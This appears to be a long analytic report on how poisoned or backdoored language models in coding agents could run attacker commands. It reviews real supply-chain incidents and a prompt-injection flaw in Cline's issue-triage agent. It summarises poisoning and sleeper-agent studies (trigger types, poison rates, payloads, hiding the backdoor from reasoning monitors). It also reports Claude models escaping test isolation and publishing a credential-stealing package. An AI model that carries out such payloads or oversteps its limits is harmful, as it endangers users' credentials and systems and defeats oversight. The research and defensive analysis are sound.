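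A poisoned model could issue a command that searches for keys and passwords and sends any it finds to an attacker. The best-documented attacks on coding tools in 2025 and 2026 were not caused by poisoned training data, but they show how far such a command could get, because a command has the same permissions whatever caused it.

### On a developer's laptop

On a laptop, an agent's command can read nearly every file the developer can open, including other projects and private documents. Developers' laptops often hold SSH keys for logging in to servers and tokens that let a program use a GitHub or cloud account without a password. Many of these keys and tokens are in plain text files or in environment variables, which are settings a command inherits from the program that started it.

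The browser also holds session cookies, which websites usually set when someone logs in to keep that person logged in. A thief who copies a valid cookie can often use the account without the password. Okta, a company that sells login systems, searched data that criminals' malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and found login tokens for a range of services. The malware ran on the victims' computers, as an agent's command would run on its user's.

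An attacker tried to exploit this kind of access in July 2025 through the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a token with too much access in the extension's build system to add malicious code to its public repository, and the code went out automatically with version 1.84.0. Tenable notes that the code was designed to call Amazon's command-line agent when the extension started. Nudge Security considered the injected commands a theoretical threat to local files and cloud resources. A syntax error made the call to the agent fail, and AWS concluded that nothing had changed on customers' systems.

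AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) warned of a later flaw in the same product. Commands in a malicious project's configuration files could run automatically once the user opened the project and agreed to trust it. According to SC Media, these commands could reach active cloud credentials and API keys until AWS released a patch on May 12, 2026.

The Nx attack of August 2025 did cause damage. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with 4.6 million downloads a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). Attackers published altered versions on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. These versions included a script that ran when someone installed the package, as npm allows. The script collected credentials and posted them to a new repository in the victim's own GitHub account, according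 to the Nx maintainers' advisory (republished by GCVE, 2025).

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the script also checked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q and tried to use them to list files that might contain secrets. According to CyberMaterial, GitGuardian, a firm that tracks leaked credentials, counted 2,349 stolen secrets, including more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens.

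The permissions of an ordinary user account limited one part of the malware. It added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a terminal opens, but the command needed administrator rights, so the computer first prompted the victim for a password. The malware normally would not have been able to access other people's accounts or a locked password manager either. But stolen credentials also work from other computers, so the damage extends to every system that accepts them.

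### In an automated build system

A build system tests, packages and releases software whenever a project changes. Each job usually runs on a temporary machine with the credentials it needs. A job that checks spelling may need none, while a release job may have a token for publishing new versions or permission to change live servers. The credential-stealing command would find no browser or private documents on such a machine, but one publishing token may be worth more than everything on a laptop. In principle, the permissions of the job that runs the command limit the damage.

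That limit failed at Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports and requests filed as GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could use prompt injection to run commands on the build machine. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

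The sorting job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the source code. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which held the publishing tokens, and an intruder could use that storage to get from the sorting job to the release job. A security researcher reported the problem on January 1, 2026, but Cline acted only after he made it public on February 9. While replacing its tokens, the company deleted the wrong one and left the exposed npm token active.

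On February 17, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed up for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The alteration only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that the users hadn't asked for. This did little harm, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the token, but not how this one did.

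The Nx attackers got their token in a similar way, without an AI agent. A job that checked the titles of proposed changes held no token, but it had permission to start the release job, which held one. The maintainers had already removed the faulty job from the main copy of the project, but it remained in older copies, and they believe the attackers used one of those.

An intruder can also use a build system to get from a laptop into a company's live systems. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated a company where an employee had opened a code editor with an Nx extension. The extension fetched the altered package, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), an intruder used access to the company's GitHub account to extract the credentials of a service account, which is an account for programs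 rather than people. On the third day, the intruder used those credentials to get the permissions of a build job that could change the company's systems on AWS. The job could also create roles, so the intruder created one with full administrator rights.

The intruder went from the stolen token to control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours. They took files, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed after three days and removed the intruder's access. Google Cloud points out that the attack would have been much slower or failed if the build job had not had standing permission to create administrators.

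### In an isolated cloud container

Some services run each coding task in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. The container holds a copy of the repository, the tools for the task and any credentials the user adds. A harmful command run there can't reach the user's laptop or browser. If the container has no network access, the command can read the project's files but can't send them anywhere, and the damage ends when the user deletes the container. If the network is open, the command can send out the source code and any secrets in it.

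Isolating a coding agent in a container limits harmful commands much more than it limits planted vulnerabilities. The agent's job is to return a finished change, and any vulnerable code in that change leaves the container with it.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. OpenAI had disclosed hacks of real systems by its own models earlier that month (Nolan, 2026).

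In one of the Anthropic tests, the setup instructions in a fictional environment mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes how the model created the package, included code to steal credentials, and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be inappropriate, but it treated the setting as a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before automated scanners had it removed. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malware, and the code sent that company's credentials back to the model, according to Willison (2026).

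The models were taking tests of hacking ability, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would attack anything during ordinary coding. But they do show that a command run in a container can cause real damage outside it if the container's operators are wrong about its network access.

### From one publishing token to many victims

A registry uses a publishing token to verify that a new version of a package comes from its maintainers. Anyone who steals the token can publish an altered version under the package's trusted name. Other people's computers then download that version, often automatically, and its install script runs with each user's permissions. If one of those users maintains another package, the script may find that package's token, and the attacker can repeat the process.

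As an invented example, suppose an altered package reaches 1,000 machines before the registry removes it, and one machine in 500 holds a token for another similarly popular package. The attacker gains two more packages, then four, then eight. If the registry removes packages twice as fast and each one reaches only 500 machines, each yields just one more on average, and the attack stops growing. A few hours' delay in removing a package can therefore make a large difference.

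The altered Nx versions were available for about four hours. At 4.6 million downloads a week, Nx would normally be downloaded about 115,000 times in that period. The number of victims must have been much lower, because many projects stay on a fixed version and automated builds download the same package repeatedly. The maintainers needed a second login step to sign in to their accounts but not to publish, so the attackers could publish with only the stolen token. Nx was one of three attacks in 2025 that together compromised more than 500 npm packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025).

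Nx and Cline have since replaced their long-lived tokens with a system in which the registry accepts new versions only from an approved build job. TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for web applications, already had such a system when a self-spreading program, or worm, hit it on May 11, 2026. VentureBeat reports that the worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, and that the campaign had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI within 48 hours. Every malicious version carried a valid signed record of where it came from, and the record was accurate because the approved build system had produced the malicious packages.

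VentureBeat also cites an estimate of 518 million affected downloads, but that figure reflects the packages' popularity, not the number of infected machines. The campaign had moved from maintainers' accounts to build systems over the previous six months, according to Security Boulevard (2026). The worm's source code became public on May 12, which makes later attacks harder to attribute. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group behind the earlier waves also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

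### What an agent adds to a malicious package

Any malicious package already has these privileges. An agent doesn't give a command any permission that the user's other programs lack, and stealing a publishing token works the same way with or without AI. In one respect an agent is easier to control than a package, because an install script normally runs without asking for approval, while a harness can show a command to the user or refuse to run it.

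A coding agent can give an attacker a new way into a system, a more flexible search, or the use of the agent's own access. The agent's role differed from case to case.

| Case | How it began | The agent's part | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A build token with too much access | The malicious code tried to call it, but failed | None found |
| Nx, August 2025 | A flaw in an automated build job | The malware tried to use it to find files | Stolen credentials; destruction at one company or more |
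| Cline, February 2026 | An exposed publishing token | It ran shell commands while reading strangers' text | An unwanted program on users' machines |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Test environments with a way out | It attacked outside systems itself | Unauthorised access to three organisations |

The most important addition is probably the new way for an attacker to get in. A malicious package does nothing until a person or program installs it, whereas at Cline a stranger only had to write a message that the agent would read. Agents also install packages themselves, and the Nx maintainers list agents among the less obvious ways their altered package could have reached a machine. Trent gives a second-hand account of a Mandiant case from September 2026, in which an intruder took over a live session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, and after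 it was installed, the intruder stole credentials and source code and released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories.

An agent also lets an attacker describe a search in plain language instead of writing code for every kind of file. The Nx case is weak evidence that this helps, because the script already stole credentials by ordinary means and Google Cloud describes only an attempt to use the AI tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) gives a stronger example. An attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems built a set of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator.

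Some agents hold their own credentials. When attackers published malicious versions of four packages from the software company SAP in April 2026, they used a coding assistant's GitHub access to commit malicious code to a corporate repository. *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP*, by the security firm Mend, describes this as new for this kind of attack. A commit from an account the project already trusts is less likely to look suspicious.

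A poisoned model would give attackers another way into a machine. The model itself would generate the harmful command, so a scanner that looks for malicious packages might find nothing.

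## Can text planted on the web make an agent run an attacker's command?

Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tamper with a model, which the Nx and Cline attackers didn't do, simply by publishing text that later becomes training data. They poisoned the pretraining data of several models, turned the models into command-line agents with clean post-training, and checked whether the agents would issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the model has to learn only one fixed command.

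Most earlier researchers added their poison after pretraining because pretraining is expensive, as *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out. The few who poisoned pretraining data measured what a chatbot wrote, whereas this study tested whether an agent took an action.

### Building a poisoned agent

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, and mixed in poisoned documents that made up at most 0.1% of the tokens. Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 H200 processors.

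The assumed attacker can only add documents to the corpus. The attacker doesn't know the model's design or how requests to the finished agent will be formatted, and can't choose where in the corpus the documents appear.

Post-training had three stages, all on clean data. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 144,000 examples of terminal commands, general questions and safe answers. They then trained the models to prefer the safer answer in each of 9,369 pairs. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on 200 command-line tasks that software can check.

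### Two kinds of document and two kinds of trigger

The researchers wrote the poison in two forms. A demonstration is an invented transcript of an agent at work, in which the user's message contains the trigger and the reply is the payload. A declaration is ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that mentions in passing that a certain situation calls for the command. Demonstrations look more like what the agent will encounter in use, while declarations have no distinctive layout that a filter could search for.

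They also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker must put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths could exist on that company's machines, and an employee may type one into a request without the attacker's help. In the 2020 attack on the music downloader, the tool's own files similarly supplied its name.

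To test the agents, the researchers wrote about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and had each agent answer every request 32 times. The table gives the results after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the payload, and the second is the share of all answers that contained it.

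| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | Declarations | 13.1% / 0.7% | 51.9% / 10.9% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| Company name in a file path | Demonstrations | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 3.2% / 0.1% |
| Rare string | Declarations | 2.1% / 0.1% | 4.0% / 0.4% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

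Declarations worked far better than demonstrations on the same requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves a "belief" about the world intact, because nothing in the clean data contradicts it. They didn't test this explanation. Variety may also account for some of the difference, since the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20.

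The triggers are harder to compare because they were tested with different requests. With the rare string, the agent got routine jobs such as finding files or checking logs, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. With the company name, it got requests to set up a system, and one published example asks it to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could come from the requests rather than the trigger.

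The exact path in the request made little difference. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the payload on 92.2% of requests with paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% of requests with new paths. So an attacker who knows whose machines to target wouldn't need to guess how their folders are arranged.

### What clean post-training did to the backdoor

Clean post-training made the backdoor easier to set off. Right after pretraining, the largest model with the company-name trigger issued the payload on an average of 30.2% of requests, with one run at 1.3% and another at 85.0%. The model hadn't yet learned the layout of an agent's conversation. Fine-tuning taught it the layout, and the rate rose to 92.0%, then stayed about the same after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). With the rare string, the rate rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1%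 after fine-tuning and 13.8% after preference training, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 10.5%.

A developer running the usual tests on these agents would have seen nothing odd. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. On a test of shell commands, the finished agents with declaration poison produced the exact expected command 11.5% of the time, and the clean agent did so 11.9% of the time.

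The payload also rarely appeared without a trigger. The poisoned agents never issued it on the 300 ordinary requests in the shell-command test. When the researchers removed the rare string from the requests used to test it, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without a trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour.

Hu and colleagues don't report testing the agents with the company-name trigger on the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. Without that test, we can't tell how closely the backdoor depends on the name. If it also fired on setup requests in general, it would reach more victims, but the developer would be more likely to notice it.

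The scores come from searching the agents' answers for the payload, so the study measures how often the model emits the payload (e in the earlier formula), not how often a command runs. In a sample of the matches, another model classified 98.5% of those for the company name, and 93.7% of those for the rare string, as commands that would download and run the script if pasted into a terminal.

### One attempt or thirty-two

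The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Hu and colleagues defend this measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. The measure fairly reflects the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, but a single user who makes one request faces a lower rate of 50.9% for the company name and 1.8% for the rare string.

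The lower rate is also the right value for e. In 10,000 trigger situations, the agent would issue about 5,090 payloads with the company-name trigger and 180 with the rare string. Even 180 would be useful to an attacker collecting passwords.

The two rates together also show that attempts at the same request aren't independent. If every answer had a separate 1.8% chance of containing the payload, 32 attempts would produce it at least once on about 44% of requests, but the measured share was 10.5%. The payload appeared on only about a tenth of the requests, in roughly one in six answers to each. An agent that retries one job many times therefore adds less risk than it would if attempts were independent, unless the job is one of the susceptible ones.

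### How many documents the attack needs

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about half a million documents, since the declarations were around 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts using declarations and the rare string, training the 4-billion-parameter model once for each amount.

| Share of tokens | Documents | Requests with a payload in any of 32 attempts | Single attempts with a payload |
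|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the payload appeared in about 22 of 32,000 answers, spread across about 14 of the 1,000 requests. The same agent never produced it when the trigger was absent, so the effect is probably real. But it is very small, and one run with each number of documents is not enough to show that 2,500 work better than 50,000.

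No run with 250 poisoned documents produced the payload at any of the three sizes. The same number was enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish. Anthropic, a partner in that study, describes that backdoor as simple and low-stakes. Planting an exact command that survives post-training seems to take more poisoned documents than planting gibberish.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the company name, the more successful trigger. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the result was zero with 250 documents and 92.7% with the full half million, and no amount in between was measured. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was given 2,500 documents with this trigger, and no payloads remained after post-training.

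The results also vary a lot from run to run, so an attacker who gets one chance at a particular model can't rely on the averages. At the full dose, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the company-name trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs that differed only in random seed. In a separate run with a smaller corpus, a model of that size reached 20.8% with the rare string after seeing 50,000 poisoned documents, while models of the same size averaged 4.0% after seeing about ten times as many in the full corpus.

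### Getting the text into a corpus

Hu and colleagues added their documents directly to FineWeb, after its makers had filtered it. A real attacker's text would first have to be collected by a web crawler and then pass filters that discard most pages. Adding documents directly doesn't test how much of that text would survive.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for comments under other people's web pages. An attacker can post comments with software, without owning or breaking into a site. The researchers copied pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and replaced real comments with their own short questions and answers. They then ran the altered copies through the software that prepares Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus.

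| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for layout, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, 1.9 million pages to get 2,500, and about 385 million to get 500,000. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post about 6,300 comments for 250 documents, 63,000 for 2,500, and 12.6 million for 500,000.

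Someone running automated accounts could post the smaller numbers of comments. Posting twelve million with the same message would be a much larger operation, and site owners would have many chances to notice. So the dose that produced 92.7% is far harder to deliver this way than the one that produced 1.4%.

These conversions probably overstate what an attacker could do. The comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than a whole poisoned document in the agent study. Of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues found, fewer than a quarter let visitors post without an account. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. For ethical reasons, the researchers tried posting only on their own test site. However, an attacker can also publish whole pages.

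Filters removed the planted comments for reasons other than their content. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, not far above the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Using a language model to rewrite the comments over several rounds to suit the filters didn't significantly improve survival either.

Some of the developer's choices make a difference. Text in automatically placed adverts never reaches the corpus, because they load separately from the page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. In one test of this rewriting, plain claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while an artificial trigger survived in 6.7%. Rewriting would probably damage a rare-string backdoor in the same way. A declaration about file paths reads more like a plain claim, but the attacker's web address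 would also have to survive intact, and nobody has tested that.

Some opponents of AI companies run tools that feed crawlers endless pages of generated nonsense, or text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 different documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also searched part of the released FineWeb corpus, which the agent study used, and found one of the 36 nonsense pages that Common Crawl had captured in the relevant months.

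That page contained no trigger or payload, and one page is no threat to a model. But it confirms that unwanted text can get from the web into training data, at roughly the rate expected from the simulated filters.

Planted code may pass training-data filters more easily than planted prose. Zhang and colleagues collected code from a service that generates faulty training data and ran it through the filters of StarCoder2, an open code model. The filters passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, even though 66.5% of the code files in a hand-checked sample had errors. The service's prose passed three text pipelines at rates from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending mostly on its format. Poisoned examples from three published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle, passed about as often as clean versions of the same files. For the code test, the researchers assumed that someone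 would first upload the files to public repositories, and they didn't train a model on any of this material.

### Larger models and subtler payloads

In the agent study, the attack was stronger on larger models. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they couldn't afford to check. Three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, are weak evidence for that forecast. All three models were also trained on the same corpus, with the same number of poisoned documents. Developers normally train larger models on more text, and poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take about 50 million documents of the kind used here.

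Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in a different experiment. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, without a trigger. A poison rate of 0.1% raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 points at both the smallest and the largest size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 of those points and the largest kept 2.6.

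Two differences might explain the disagreement. The preference showed up on ordinary questions, so fine-tuning may well correct it, while a backdoor lies dormant during clean training because its trigger doesn't appear. The preference experiment also repeated just 40 written examples for each pair of companies, so the models had little variety to learn from. It is too early to treat growth with size as a general rule for pretraining poison.

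The training was simpler than that of a commercial agent. The agent study left out a phase that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which the model sees mainly selected, high-quality text. More clean text might weaken a backdoor, as further clean training slowly did in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. But the phase might strengthen the backdoor if some of the poison passed as high-quality text and so appeared more often. The reinforcement learning was also light, with 200 tasks that the agent had to solve in a single turn, whereas a commercial coding agent may take hundreds of steps.

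The payload was the same command every time, so the model could memorise it. Hu and colleagues didn't test commands that adapt to the machine they run on, or an agent that inserts a subtle vulnerability into each codebase it edits. To insert such a vulnerability, the model would have to recognise where a flaw could go and write one that fits the surrounding code. It is unknown whether poisoned web text can teach a model to do that, and whether the ability would survive post-training.

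## Can a fine-tuned model wait for a trigger in a repository or tool output?

An attacker who fine-tunes a model and publishes it has far more control than one who can only post text on the web. *Kerkoporta*, a November 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft, tested the first kind of attack by training models that could already work as coding agents to issue a harmful command when a certain word appeared in tool output.

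A trigger in tool output works well against an agent because the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the unfinished tasks noted in a project. The agent searches the files, and one of the results contains the trigger. The model then requests the attacker's command alongside its next ordinary search, the harness runs both, and the final answer mentions only the unfinished tasks.

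With autocomplete, the attacker had to predict what code would surround the cursor. An agent may read file names, logs, error messages and web pages in one session, so the attacker has many more places to put a trigger. The trigger can also be a meaningless word, because training has already linked that word to the command, whereas an injected instruction has to spell out what the agent should do.

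### Training the backdoor in

The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They imagine an attacker who fine-tunes one of these models, advertises it as an improvement and puts it online for anyone to download. The attacker can't choose who uses it or in which harness.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on recorded coding sessions in which a much larger Qwen model solved about 2,400 tasks in Claude Code. They altered copies of some sessions so that the trigger appeared in tool output and the agent responded with the payload. They paired each altered session with a matching one that had no trigger, in which the agent continued its work. The pairs teach the model to react to the trigger and not to tool output in general.

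The study's poison rate is the ratio of altered sessions to clean ones, so 50% means one altered session for every two clean ones. The final mix also includes the matching sessions, so altered sessions make up about a quarter of it at the 50% rate and about a sixth at the 25% rate.

The researchers tried three payloads, each in a separate model. The first deletes the project's files, which also ends the task. The second sends the attacker every command the user runs afterwards, and the third lets the attacker connect to the machine. The agent can still finish its task after running the second or third payload.

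### From familiar tasks to unfamiliar repositories

On new tasks of the same kind as the training sessions, the attacks succeeded in 85.9% to 100% of trials at both poison rates. A harder test used five open-source repositories that were not used in training. The researchers put the trigger in a file name or inside a file, then gave the agent an ordinary request, such as summarising the project or describing how its tests were organised. They ran each request 20 times and counted only runs in which the agent came across the trigger.

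| Harm | 4 billion, 25% poison | 4 billion, 50% poison | 9 billion, 25% poison | 9 billion, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leaks the user's later commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Opens the machine to the attacker | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

These rates count only commands that ran and had the intended effect, whereas the agent study by Hu and colleagues counted any matching command in the model's answer. Almost every payload the models issued worked. When an attack failed at the lower poison rate, it was usually because the model didn't react to the trigger.

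Results varied widely between repositories, which the averages don't show. At the 25% poison rate, the smaller model issued its payload in at least 90% of runs on one repository and never on another, whichever payload it had learned. The tests covered only five repositories, so the averages might be quite different on another five. Results were much more even at the higher poison rate. The larger model wasn't consistently easier to backdoor than the smaller one.

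The payload almost never appeared without the trigger. The one exception in this test was a 9-billion-parameter model that opened the machine to the attacker in five of 20 runs without the trigger on a single repository.

No person approved commands in these experiments, but judging by Anthropic's test of permission prompts, asking for approval would have stopped only a small share of the attacks.

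### Losing and regaining coding skill

The poisoned fine-tuning made both models worse at their normal work, which could have put users off. The second stage of the attack was therefore brief reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 coding tasks without the trigger. The table shows average scores on two sets of tasks, one in a terminal and one of real bugs from GitHub projects, along with the success rate on the unfamiliar repositories.

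| Model | Stage | Terminal tasks | GitHub bugs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion | After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion | After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

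*Kerkoporta* concludes that reinforcement learning recovers "most or all" of the lost skill. That fits the smaller model, which ended up better than the original on terminal tasks, but the 9-billion-parameter model barely improved. Its scores are much higher without the tasks on which it ran out of time, but users would still notice an agent that often fails to finish. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to reason longer, and the larger one ran out of time on twice as many of the GitHub bugs as before.

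The smaller model's gain is also relative to the original model, which didn't get the extra reinforcement learning. A clean model with the same training might have improved just as much. Even so, a user choosing between the two downloads would see only that the poisoned one scored higher on terminal tasks.

The backdoor survived this training stage almost unchanged, probably because the trigger never appeared in the tasks. But the attacker ran the training and could stop as soon as the scores recovered, so it was a weaker test of the backdoor's durability than a long clean-up by a suspicious developer would be.

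### Moving to another harness

The recorded sessions came from Claude Code, but a victim might run the model in another harness. The researchers tested models trained at the 50% rate, without further training, in Codex and in Pi, an open-source harness.

| Harness | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

The drop is probably related to the format of tool calls, since Pi's shell tool resembles Claude Code's, while Codex requires the model to wrap the command differently. Results also varied widely by repository. In Codex, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in every run on one repository and in none on another.

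An attacker can also deliberately confine the backdoor to one harness. The researchers trained models to activate the backdoor only if the trigger appeared and the harness offered a particular tool that comes with Claude Code. With the tool present, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or switched to Pi. A security team that tests a downloaded model in its own simplified harness could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the harness its developers use.

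### What the attacker has to control

The attacker in this study picks the training sessions, the poison rate and the training method, and can keep adjusting them until the attack works, unlike someone who slips a few files into another company's training data. This attack also requires victims to download a small model from a stranger, and the attacker has to put the trigger where the victims' agents will read it, as with the rare string in the pretraining study.

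Another weakness of the attack lies in the reasoning that Qwen3.5 models write before they act. In the altered sessions, this text openly acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When the researchers left those acknowledgements out, success on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. The larger model still succeeded in 60.9% of trials on familiar tasks, so what it had learned applied only to situations like those in its training.

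A person or program that reads the reasoning could therefore catch the attack before the command runs. However, *Kerkoporta* cites Severi and colleagues (2026), who poisoned a model in stages until it produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked innocent. The same method might hide this backdoor from such a check, but *Kerkoporta* leaves that to future work.

A different Microsoft project doesn't use fine-tuning. Its technique, Lazarus, edits a few of the model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. It repurposes rarely active neurons to detect the trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to insert a short payload.

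TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which the edited model was helping to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns, then the server returned a connection error and the model issued a command to download and run a script. An error like this can occur in any project, so the attacker wouldn't have to plant it, but it could also occur while someone is testing the model. A date trigger can avoid that problem, because a backdoor set for next January stays inactive in every test before then.

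To use Lazarus, an attacker needs write access to the file that holds the model's weights, which they could get by publishing a model or breaking into a company's storage. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that comparing the file with the original would reveal the change, but that only works if a trustworthy original exists. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

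### Poison in recorded agent sessions

An attacker can poison a training dataset instead of publishing a poisoned model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both methods. Datasets matter because developers often train agents on recorded sessions, which they collect from outside suppliers or produce by having a stronger "teacher" model do tasks on its own.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways for poison to enter this process. One group of agents handled shop and airline customers through a set of tools, and the other used websites. Neither group wrote code. The payload for both was an action that sent private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server.

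The simplest route was to supply poisoned sessions to the developer. For the shop agent, the researchers added poisoned samples to 4,000 clean ones. Adding 40 had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time with 80 and 97.1% of the time with 100. For the web agent, which had about 45,000 clean samples, 225 poisoned samples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 raised the attack's success rate to 99.1%. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones.

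These amounts are much smaller than Kerkoporta's, but the two studies tested agents under different conditions. Boisvert and colleagues tested each agent in the same kind of environment it had trained in. Under similar conditions, Kerkoporta's attacks also worked well at the lower poison rate, and Kerkoporta reports no rates below 25%. The attacks needed the higher rate to work in unfamiliar repositories, and the shop agent wasn't tested in an unfamiliar environment.

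The type of trigger may also explain part of the difference. With 5% poison, the web agent responded to a trigger made of natural text in 98.2% of trials, but to a random string of similar length in only 8.4%. Kerkoporta used an artificial word as its trigger. A more natural trigger might need less poison, but it would also be more likely to appear by accident.

In the second route, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. The backdoor survived thousands of clean samples, and its success rate stayed above 90% for the customer-service agent and at 100% for the web agent. These models started with high poisoning rates, 50% and 25%, so a backdoor planted with a hundred poisoned samples might be easier to remove.

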